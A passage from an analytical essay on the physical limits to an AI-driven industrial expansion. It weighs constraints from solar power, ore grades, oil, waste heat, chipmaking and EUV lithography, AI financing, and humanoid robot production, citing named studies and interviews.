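According to Fraunhofer ISE, the world installed 602 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, up from 456 in 2023, bringing the total to about 2,157 gigawatts. These ratings are for full sun, and average output is about a seventh of that. Capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, which is nearly the explosive rate, and it did so with human workers. Philipps and Warmuth still give about 27% in 2026. However, solar supplied only 5.5% of the world's electricity in 2023.

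The energy needed to make panels did not limit solar growth in 2024. With a payback time of one year, making the panels installed that year took about a third as much energy as all existing panels produced, so solar could have grown about three times as fast before using all of that energy.厂Panel production doesn't seem to have been the constraint either, since factories made about 703 gigawatts of panels in 2024, more than builders installed.

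That leaves demand, land, storage, grid connections and construction. About 99.6% of solar capacity feeds into a grid, so new solar farms usually depend on someone else to extend lines and install transformers. Storage has spread unevenly. In Germany, the share of new home systems with a battery rose from less than 20% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2023, but the share among large solar farms was only around 7%. An industrial loop needs the large farms, but it could avoid part of the grid problem by putting factories beside the panels, which would also save most of the energy that goes into long transmission lines.

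Solar farm construction is only partly automated. Some companies use machines that drive posts into the ground or lift panels into place, but each machine does only one step, and the job also includes grading the site, wiring, testing and repairs. Standard panels are also hard for robots to install because they are heavy and breakable and have to be bolted to a frame. Solar film from a roll would be much easier to install, so redesigning panels for robots might advance automation as much as improving the robots would.

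The supply chain is also concentrated in China, which makes about 80% of the world's solar panels and more than 95% of some components, including the silicon wafers. Any other country that wanted its own closed loop would first have to build most of that industry.

### Ores that get poorer

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as people have ever mined, about 800 million tons. Miners have already used up much of the best ore. The average grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so producing a ton of copper now requires digging and crushing about four times as much rock.

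*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining capital each ton of metal would need, compared with today, in a larger economy:

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a tenfold expansion takes less than four years. By then copper mines would be working ore containing about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out. Its atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

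Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminum motors are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which hardly matters in a pump but could matter in a robot's arm. Ore is plentiful, since aluminum makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, but smelting a ton of the metal takes around 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing copper with aluminum therefore relieves a shortage of copper ore but increases demand for power, which is already the slowest part of a solar economy to expand.

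Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, is harder to replace. Ferrite magnets are a cheap alternative, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Dysprosium isn't rare overall, but it occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths, so a loop would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as it used and discard the rest.

Poorer ore takes more equipment to mine, but mining is such a small part of the loop that realistic increases for all the metals together lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year. This estimate counts only the extra equipment, not the years it can take to find a deposit and open a mine. For a loop that doubles every year or two, that delay could easily matter more than the grade of the ore.

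Binder's thin solar power system would face different shortages. Supplying 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, would take about 9 million tons of iodine and 0.3 million tons of cesium, both more than today's known reserves. Seawater contains plenty of iodine. Cesium would be harder to find, but other perovskite recipes may not need it.

### Oil

Oil runs short much sooner than metal, because people burn most of it. In its main text, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building more capital would largely exhaust the oil at a fourfold expansion, but its appendix gives a figure of about twofold.

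According to the appendix, people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second copy of today's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including oil burned for other purposes in the meantime. The remaining oil would therefore be enough for one and a half to two more copies, bringing the capital stock to about two and a half to three times its present size.

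Natural gas could support an eight- to tenfold expansion and coal a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. A loop that starts on fossil fuels would still have to replace oil within its first two doublings, while building everything else. At one doubling a year, it would have to produce electric trucks and mining machines almost from the start.

### Land and waste heat

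In a sunny place, Binder's film delivers about 40 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. Supplying the world's present energy use of 20 terawatts would take about 500,000 square kilometers of film, roughly the area of Spain. Covering a tenth of the world's land could supply 30 times present use, an increase of about five doublings, and covering all of it could supply 300 times, or about eight doublings.

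Nuclear power needs far less land but adds heat to the planet, as fossil fuels do. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. By their figures the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. It gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of a percent. Starting from an average surface temperature of 288 kelvins (15 °C) and ignoring clouds, ice and other feedbacks, this gives:

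| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 times | 2.6 | 0.07 °C |
| 1% | 61 times | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 610 times | 9.2 | 7 °C |

This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. Waste heat is trivial for the first few doublings but becomes a serious problem by about the eighth or ninth.

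Solar power is different because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. Panels over bright desert can still add considerable heat, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) is too generous in calling solar power thermodynamically safe for this reason. If sand absorbs 65% of sunlight and a dark panel absorbs 90%, then under average sunlight of 200 watts per square meter, each square meter of panel adds 50 watts of heat while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Over dark ground or water, the extra heat would be close to zero.

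### Thermodynamic objections to explosive growth

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. This would take about 22,000 times present energy use, or 14 doublings, which growth of 0.15 per year would reach in 67 years. A blog post about their paper, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), points out that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before then.

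The calculation takes the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, 0.15, and applies it to all the energy the world uses. But AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At the same growth rate, AI would take about 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world does now, and the 67 years would start from there. The date is therefore much too early as a forecast for data centers. An industrial loop that doubled every year would complete the 14 doublings in 14 years, so the date would be much too late for it.

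In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that a planet like Earth stops being habitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1% a year. That growth also amounts to about 14 doublings. The result is the same whether the energy comes from the planet or from its star, which is another reason not to treat solar power as permanently exempt from this limit.

These physical limits restrict how large the loop can get on Earth, but they don't prevent it from starting. Waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight at sixty times present energy use, which would already be an enormous industrial expansion. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would take almost 16 years to reach that level. Zhu and Zhu argue that heat will become the main constraint on AI within decades, but they don't estimate how much heat the Earth can take, so their argument doesn't show that the limit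 is any closer.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (Herrmann-Pillath, 2025) raises an objection that would apply from the beginning. Erasing information always releases some heat, real computers release far more than the theoretical minimum, and large AI models process enormous amounts of data. Herrmann-Pillath concludes that AI can't cause explosive growth because its energy needs would tighten the thermodynamic limits too quickly. He also argues that faster growth means the economy uses more material and things become obsolete faster.

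Herrmann-Pillath gives no figures, and his conclusion depends on them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a 12-kilowatt server can replace about 130 workers, or 92 watts each, roughly the power a human body uses at rest. At that level, computing would be a minor use of energy. If replacing a worker took 1,000 times as much computing, it would use 92 kilowatts, almost 40 times the average person's share of world energy use, and Herrmann-Pillath would be right about the start of the loop as well as its end. Better chips and software could close that gap, since today's computers use far more energy than the theoretical minimum.

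Moving industry into space would raise the heat limit on energy use, but only if the energy is used there as well as collected there, because power beamed down still ends up as heat on Earth. Zhu and Zhu add that machines are hard to cool in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Large data centers in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometers.

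## Chips: the hardest part of the loop to close

The growth estimates so far assume that a loop with enough money can buy enough chips. Robots need chips, data centers consist largely of them, and the most advanced chips depend on a machine that only one company in the world makes. Chips are the most likely real example of a part like the special transformer in the two-good economy, which came from a slow-growing outside firm and slowed the whole loop to that firm's growth rate.

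A simple chip loop already exists. An AI company rents chips, sells the work its models do on them, and spends the income on more chips. Some of the new chips run more copies of the models and others train better ones, so the next round can earn more. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies have been tripling or quadrupling their computing power each year while their revenue has grown four- or fivefold. At that pace, the revenue from each round can help pay for a larger one, but only if someone designs the extra chips and builds the factories to make them.

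### Better chips and more chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two loops through which AI could increase the supply of computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, and existing fabs then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the materials, and build and run more fabs.

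| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit fabs and print new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new fabs | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

"Accelerate" here means that each doubling of computing power takes less time than the last. The odds are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research before chip production, which also needs capable robots.

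The technology loop has a strong record. Between 1971 and 2011, according to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, or about four doublings of investment for 20 doublings of computing power. But AI could supply only part of what that investment bought, because chip research also needs test wafers and new equipment.

It is also unclear how strongly the process reinforces itself. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth*, an essay that draws on the history of the semiconductor industry, points out that chipmakers have used their own improved hardware for decades. The industry grew faster than the world economy, but its growth did not keep accelerating. Chipmakers have also used AI for decades in lithography, fault-finding and scheduling, according to Hutcheson (2025) in *The Chip Insider*. The trade association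 SEMI now sees a "virtuous cycle" in which AI helps design the chips that run better AI (*Analyzing AI-Driven Growth*). That is plausible, but nobody can tell how strong the cycle is without measurements of how much faster design has become.

Better chips also need more expensive factories. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years. Conversable Economist (2025) puts the cost of an advanced one at more than $10 billion and notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on plants and equipment.

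### The supply chain a loop would have to copy

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls chipmaking the most precise manufacturing process in existence. It takes several industries:

| Stage | What happens | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits, and mask makers turn the layout into stencils | Nvidia, Google |
| Materials | Suppliers purify silicon, slice it into wafers and make light-sensitive chemicals | Specialist chemical firms |
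| Equipment | Toolmakers build the machines that print, etch and coat wafers | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Processors | Fabs put each wafer through thousands of steps | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Memory | Separate fabs make chips that hold the data | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | Plants join processors and memory into one unit | TSMC |

Few companies can do the hardest steps. According to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could then make processors with features below 10 nanometers at commercial scale, apart from limited production in China.

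The tightest bottleneck is lithography, which prints the circuits. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Inside each machine, a laser hits falling droplets of tin, which give off the light. Mirrors direct the light onto a patterned mask, which reflects it, and more mirrors focus the reflected pattern onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move fast in opposite directions but must stay aligned to within about a nanometer.

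In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that more than 10,000 suppliers contribute to these machines. He guessed that Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people working on them.

A loop could partly rely on older technology. Chinese fabs make 7-nanometer chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times with an older kind of light. Patel thinks the industry might return to such chips if it were desperate enough, but they use more power and run current AI models much worse. Older processes are good enough for most of the chips that control motors and power supplies, so a shortage of EUV machines would limit the loop's AI before its robot bodies.

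### The work people still do

People hardly touch a wafer once it enters an advanced fab. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States explains that purpose-built equipment already processes the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair it. Humanoid robots would therefore add little to the output of a working fab.

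Getting a fab to that point takes much more human work. Crews pour foundations and build cleanrooms. ASML's staff assemble each EUV machine in the Netherlands, test it, take it apart, fly it to the customer and put it together again. Process engineers then raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

Yield is hard to improve by thought alone. A small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. So engineers run real wafers, look for the causes of failures, adjust the process and run it again. AI can analyze each batch much faster, but the next batch still takes time to make.

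| Task | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Build a data center | Less than a year; eight months for the fastest |
| Build a fab | Two to four years |
| Receive an EUV machine after ordering it | 12 to 18 months |
| Process one wafer | Up to several months |
| Reach good yields with a new advanced process | One to two years |

Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, the Samsung engineer thinks advanced chip capacity would grow by only 17% or 18% a year over the next two to three years, up from 14%. He describes this as a guess based on experience.

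These delays limit how soon a fab can start, but not how many fabs can be built at once, since concrete takes as long to harden at one site as at a hundred. Suppose a fab takes three years from groundbreaking to good yields. For capacity to grow by 30% a year, the fabs under construction must have 1.2 times the capacity of those already running. For it to double every year, they must have seven times the capacity. Growth of 30% a year seems achievable if the industry expects the demand. Doubling every year would take far more builders, toolmakers and process engineers than exist, so it would depend on robots and AI doing most of their work.

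### A small cost with a large effect

Patel works out how many EUV machines it takes to supply AI data centers. Enough of Nvidia's new Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data center require about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, 6,000 wafers of slightly older ones and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each of the most advanced wafers goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. With the other wafers included, the total is roughly 2 million passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it can do

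75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Making a gigawatt of chips therefore takes about three and a half machines working for a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion. Even if the machines wore out after a year, they would make up little more than 2% of the data center's cost, and they last much longer than that.

Binder argues that chips will not hold back the loop because shares like this one are small and growth would stay fast even if robots and computing cost ten times as much. A small share also gives suppliers a strong reason to expand, because customers could pay several times today's price for an EUV machine with little effect on the cost of a data center.

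Critics reply that a product's share of costs is a poor measure of what people would lose without it. Chips made up less than 0.3% of world GDP until recently, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, yet most modern industry would stop without them. A tenfold increase in cost also differs from a shortage. Binder's calculation assumes that anyone who pays the higher price gets the chips, but in a shortage, extra money mostly raises sellers' profits until someone has trained more mirror makers and built more workshops.

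The critics are right about the measure. Whether a shortage would last depends on how quickly others can learn these skills. Forethought notes that chip researchers often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, so AI systems would at first have little data to learn from. But once one system had mastered a skill, its owners could copy it as often as they liked.

If Binder is right, chip prices might jump at first, but the whole supply chain would then expand and electricity would become the slowest part of the loop, as it does in his model of the transition. If the critics are right, power plants and data center buildings will be ready before the chips are, old chips will keep their value, and toolmakers' waiting lists will get longer even though customers are willing to pay more.

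### Signs of a shortage in 2026

So far, events seem to fit the critics' predictions better. Patel recalls that packaging was the main constraint on AI a few years ago, followed by power. Both have simpler supply chains, and companies found ways to expand them. By March 2026 he considered chips the main constraint again. Nvidia's H100 chips, then about three years old, cost about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years, yet some AI companies had agreed to rent them for as much as $2.40 an hour.

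Memory is also in short supply. According to the investor service Longport's summary of Patel's interview, the memory that AI chips use takes about four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, which could halve smartphone shipments. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

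ASML will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 either, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026), and some customers already want to order for 2030. The company broke ground on a large new site in September, but the first phase will not be ready until 2029.

However, suppliers' expectations cause part of the shortage. Patel says suppliers have lived through many booms and busts and do not believe forecasts of AI demand, so each company in the chain plans for less than its customers want. In March he expected ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. By July, ASML (2026) was planning to raise its capacity of about 65 machines a year by 30% for 2027 and looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring it to about 110 machines a year in 2028, two years earlier than Patel had expected.

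Some of the increase comes from working faster. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. ASML is also upgrading machines that customers already own.

### How far the machines could stretch

In a second interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel estimated that the world will add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. The table compares these estimates with ASML's plans. It starts from 275 working EUV machines, the middle of Patel's range, and assumes that no machines are retired, ASML carries out both expansions, and every gigawatt takes three and a half machines.

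| Year | EUV machines built | Working at year's end | Growth in working machines | Share that AI chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% | 34% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% | 46% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% | 51% |

Production of AI chips can grow faster than the machines' total output for a while, by using more of the machines that now make chips for phones and personal computers. Once AI chips take up nearly all the machines, their production can grow only as fast as the number of machines and the output of each one allow. The number of machines is growing by about 25% a year, a little below the explosive rate of 30%. Doubling the number in 2027 would take 340 new machines, four times as many as ASML plans to make.

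These figures count against the Samsung engineer's forecast, because demand alone is increasing the number of machines faster than he expected chip capacity to grow even with AGI and robots. But he said he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, and ASML's plans fall far short of that.

Better chips ease the limit considerably. Patel says new AI chips do three to five times as much work per watt as those that companies installed two years ago. If performance keeps tripling every two years and a gigawatt of chips still takes three and a half lithography machines, then 25% more machines a year would let the computing power that fabs produce more than double every year. A loop that keeps improving its chips might have enough computing power even if lithography expands slowly. Binder's main calculation holds technology fixed, which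 makes most of his results cautious but also makes a shortage of these machines more serious.

Revenue is growing at a similar pace. Nvidia's quarterly revenue about doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported in November 2026 (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also rises when chip prices rise.

### Terafab

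The most ambitious attempt to escape the shortage is Terafab, a joint project of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. Musk announced it in March 2026, arguing that existing chipmakers were expanding too slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* describes a plan to make processors, memory and masks, and to package and test the chips, all in one building. The goal is to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI chips a year, mostly for space. Musk put the world's output at about 20 gigawatts a year and gave no date for reaching the goal.

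The plans have since grown. Hong (2026), in *Everything's bigger in Texas*, reports a first investment of $16.8 billion in a 100-million-square-foot factory. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that SpaceX cited $55 billion, and perhaps as much as $119 billion, in its application to the county. Intel has joined the project, and TSMC is discussing a partnership.

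Those sums would still not buy a terawatt a year. Patel's interviewer estimated, using SemiAnalysis's model, that fabs able to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year cost about $6 billion. IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026) says the factory would start 100,000 wafers a month and later a million. With Patel's figures for wafers and machines, this gives:

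| Resource | AI chips it could supply per year |
|---|---|
| $119 billion of fabs | 20 gigawatts |
| A million wafers a month | 52 gigawatts |
| All the EUV machines ASML can build in 2026 | 19 gigawatts |
| Terafab's goal | 1,000 gigawatts |

Reaching the goal with chips like Nvidia's would take about 3,500 EUV machines, more than ten times as many as the world has. Better chips would lower that number, but probably not enough to make the goal feasible soon. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) notes that Musk has no background in chipmaking and often misses his own deadlines. Even so, if Terafab spent the full $119 billion well, it could supply as many AI chips as Musk believes the whole world was making when he announced the project.

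Terafab would also close less of the loop than its single building suggests. It has asked Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for prices, and ASML counts it as a customer, so it depends on the same toolmakers as other chipmakers. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) reports that the plant will employ at least 3,000 people. If the initial $16.8 billion supports only that many jobs, the investment is $5.6 million per job, so replacing those workers with robots would save little compared with making the buildings and equipment cheaper.

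### Who pays for the boom

Today's AI boom would already be a financial loop if AI companies paid for all their new chips with revenue from customers. Some have moved in that direction. Patel says computing power costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt each year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic can spend the difference on training better models, and it made a profit in the second quarter of 2026.

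OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Patel thought it might become profitable in the third quarter, but The Next Web reported in November that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Most of the money for construction still comes from sources other than AI revenue. Patel estimates that companies will invest a little over $1 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2026. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's revenue would cover about 4% of that, even if it had no other costs. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $600 billion, much of which they can pay for with income from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. OpenAI and Anthropic also raised a combined $140 billion from investors early in the year. Patel expects AI companies' revenue to reach hundreds of billions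 of dollars in 2027 and investment to reach about $2 trillion.

Today's boom is therefore only a partial loop. AI revenue pays for some of the next chips, but AI does little of the physical work of making them. People still build the fabs, polish the mirrors and install the machines. In Binder's model of the transition, the automated economy builds much of its own equipment from the start, which the AI industry cannot do yet. If outside investors pulled back, the industry could keep running its existing chips but would probably have to expand much more slowly.

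## Robots: how much physical work machines can do

In a closed production loop, robots would have to do physical jobs such as polishing mirrors and installing lithography machines. They would also have to machine parts, dig ore, build factories, and assemble and repair equipment, but they would not need to be able to cook or look after children.

In the fifth part of his series, Binder takes the occupations a fast-growing automated economy would need and splits them into activities, using a US government database of what people do at work.

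| Kind of work | Share of the loop's labor | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, planning and tasks the loop could drop | More than half | Software, or nothing |
| Driving and operating machines | 6% | Sensors and controls on the machine |
| Inspecting things and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Moving and handling things | 33% | Robots |

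About half of the handling happens in factories, 32% outdoors, and 18% in maintenance and repair. Out of every 100 hours of labor, that is roughly 17 hours in factories, 11 outdoors and 6 on repairs. Hours are an imperfect guide to importance, though, because a plant with a broken pump may be unable to do its other work until the pump is repaired.

### What robot labor costs

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labor that costs $30 an hour. A week has 168 hours, so

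$30,000 / (168 × $30) ≈ 6 weeks

The price is plausible. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Speed and working hours are much less certain. The last column of this table spreads the price over a two-year working life.

| Price | Speed compared with a person | Hours per week | Payback time | Cost of doing an hour of human work |
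|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Equal | 168 | 6 weeks | $1.70 |
| $30,000 | A third | 168 | 18 weeks | $5.10 |
| $100,000 | Equal | 168 | 20 weeks | $5.70 |
| $100,000 | A third | 168 | 60 weeks | $17 |
| $100,000 | A third | 40 | 250 weeks | $72 |

Even the slow, expensive robot is a bargain if it runs around the clock, but at 40 hours a week it wears out long before it has paid for itself.

These figures leave out electricity, repairs, computing and supervision. Supervision could easily matter most at first. If one person has to watch three robots that each work at a third of human speed, together they do one person's work and save no labor. Fitting an industrial arm into a production line also typically costs several times as much as the arm itself, because engineers have to plan every motion in advance. AI that could plan the motions itself would remove much of that cost.

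### More output from human workers

Robots might not be the first source of growth. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and telling each person what to do next. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines, which can copy themselves faster than large ones, take over production.

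They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three numbers:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers perform like the best | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Average firms perform like the best | 3 | Firms far above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers move to manual work | 2 | A guess |

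The product is 12, rounded to 10. But the first two factors overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they have good workers. The third assumes that doubling the number of workers doubles output, but in the textbook production function, doubling labor without adding machines raises output by only about 60%. One reader also pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may not be enough people to double the manual workforce.

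With more cautious factors of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.2, the gain is threefold, and with the top of each range it is fifteenfold. Another reader argued that the best workers might outperform the average by much more than Davidson and Hadshar assume, but the reply was that most studies of manual work find no such extreme performers. All of these figures come from differences among existing workers and firms, which are weak evidence for what AI coaching would achieve. Even perfect coaching also can't speed up steps limited by equipment, such as the time a furnace takes to heat up.

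A threefold effect is therefore easier to defend than a tenfold one, and it would still be large, equivalent to about 25% a year for five years. Coaching would also help with the last tasks that still need humans, because the loop could draw on people who had never done that work.

### The first doubling of the robot population

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-replicating robots could initially double in about a year. They start with a hypothetical population of humanoids that has to copy itself without human help and build its own factories from scratch. This gives a range of doubling times, and they argue that real robots would probably be towards the faster end because people would help and companies could convert existing factories. As a check, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

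Their appendix, however, ends with a first doubling time of "a few years". If that means three years, the growth rate is only 0.23 a year, slightly below the explosive threshold.

Either figure is far longer than the six-week payback time. The payback calculation compares a robot's price with the wages it saves, but wages can't be turned directly into robots. Doubling the number of robots also requires twice as many machine tools, buildings and power plants, and robots are only a small part of what the loop has to build.

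Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first doubling takes a year, the population would grow about 500-fold (nine doublings) in a little over five years. If the first doubling takes three years, the same growth would take almost 16 years. Both cases assume that everything else the robots need gets cheaper at the same pace, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge may not happen.

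### Whether AGI would know what to build

Automating physical work requires robot designs that can do the work, as well as enough robots. Binder's fifth study argues that AGI would solve the design problem quickly. People already drive vehicles, fly drones and perform surgery by remote control, so an AI that can do any remote job should be able to learn to operate the same machines. Binder adds that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. These machines were physically capable of skilled work but needed a person to control them.

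The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees about hands. He argues that today's humanoids will not learn human dexterity without a sense of touch comparable to ours, which relies on about 17,000 sensors in the skin of each hand. Binder replies that most jobs don't require such dexterity. People farm and weld with prosthetic hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory robot can weld without fingers if its torch is bolted to its arm.

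Recent demonstrations favor Binder. In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had worked on robots at Google for eight years, published a set of manipulation tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set harder tasks, which remain unsolved.

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it fails. If a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Binder expects AGI to notice most mistakes and correct them, as people do. That seems reasonable for a dropped screw, but less so for a cracked casting or a damaged cable inside a wall.

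He guesses that today's hardware couldn't do a few percent of tasks, even with AGI. The hardest are threading floppy cables through machines and working by touch in places a camera can't see. Much of this work is in maintenance and repair. If these tasks made up 3% of all labor and all of them fell within the 6% that goes into repairs, half of repair work would still need people. Existing repair crews could then look after only twice as much equipment before the loop needed more trained workers.

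Binder's case is strongest for factories, where designers can change the product, the machines and the building to suit robots. His case for construction is the weakest because he relied on a general judgment that the work needs little precision and that machines already supply the force, instead of examining each task.

### Factories without humanoids

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks humanoids are the wrong machines for advanced factories. In *Toward deep automation* he considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot would perform them one after another, but a production line could use 1,000 simple devices that each repeat a single motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line costs as much as 10 robots and matches the output of 10,000.

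The thousandfold advantage depends on volume. If the loop needs only as many products as 10 robots could make, the line costs as much as those robots and runs only nine hours a year. Single-motion devices are therefore much better suited to making screws, motors and solar cells than to making a factory's only furnace.

Designing and building the special machines takes most of the skilled work, and Drexler expects AI to take over the design. He mentions a Chinese company that used AI to help engineer a chess-playing robot. The robot's arm would have raised the price to around $40,000, but the company says it got the cost down to $1,000.

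A loop that doubles every year has to install as much equipment each year as it already owns, so jobs such as assembling production lines would never stop. Drexler considers these one-off jobs among the least important to automate because they happen rarely, which is true in a factory that runs for 20 years. His argument greatly reduces the number of humanoids the loop needs for making parts, but leaves installation, construction and repair to more adaptable machines.

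### How quickly factories could produce humanoids

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many of those adaptable machines the world could make. In its scenario, humanoids become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and buyers suddenly want as many as they can get.

The first delay is construction. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. These would need 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

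The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If the world's current output all went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 of them a year. Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in output plausible if demand rises sharply.

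| Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 | What it would take |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Reducer makers carry out roughly their current plans |
| 5 to 10 million | Reducer output grows very quickly and several waves of factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Unusual luck, and probably simple hands |

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, published by 80,000 Hours, Todd (2025) gives a far higher estimate, suggesting that converted car factories could bring production to about a billion robots a year within five years. The calculation is based on weight. Carmakers make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, it would produce about 840 million of them. But if each robot used six planetary reducers, the type used in load-bearing joints, these robots would need about 1,700 times as many reducers as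 the world now makes. Car factories have plenty of steel and floor space, but reducers would be scarce, so the calculation is more useful as a long-run ceiling than as a five-year forecast.

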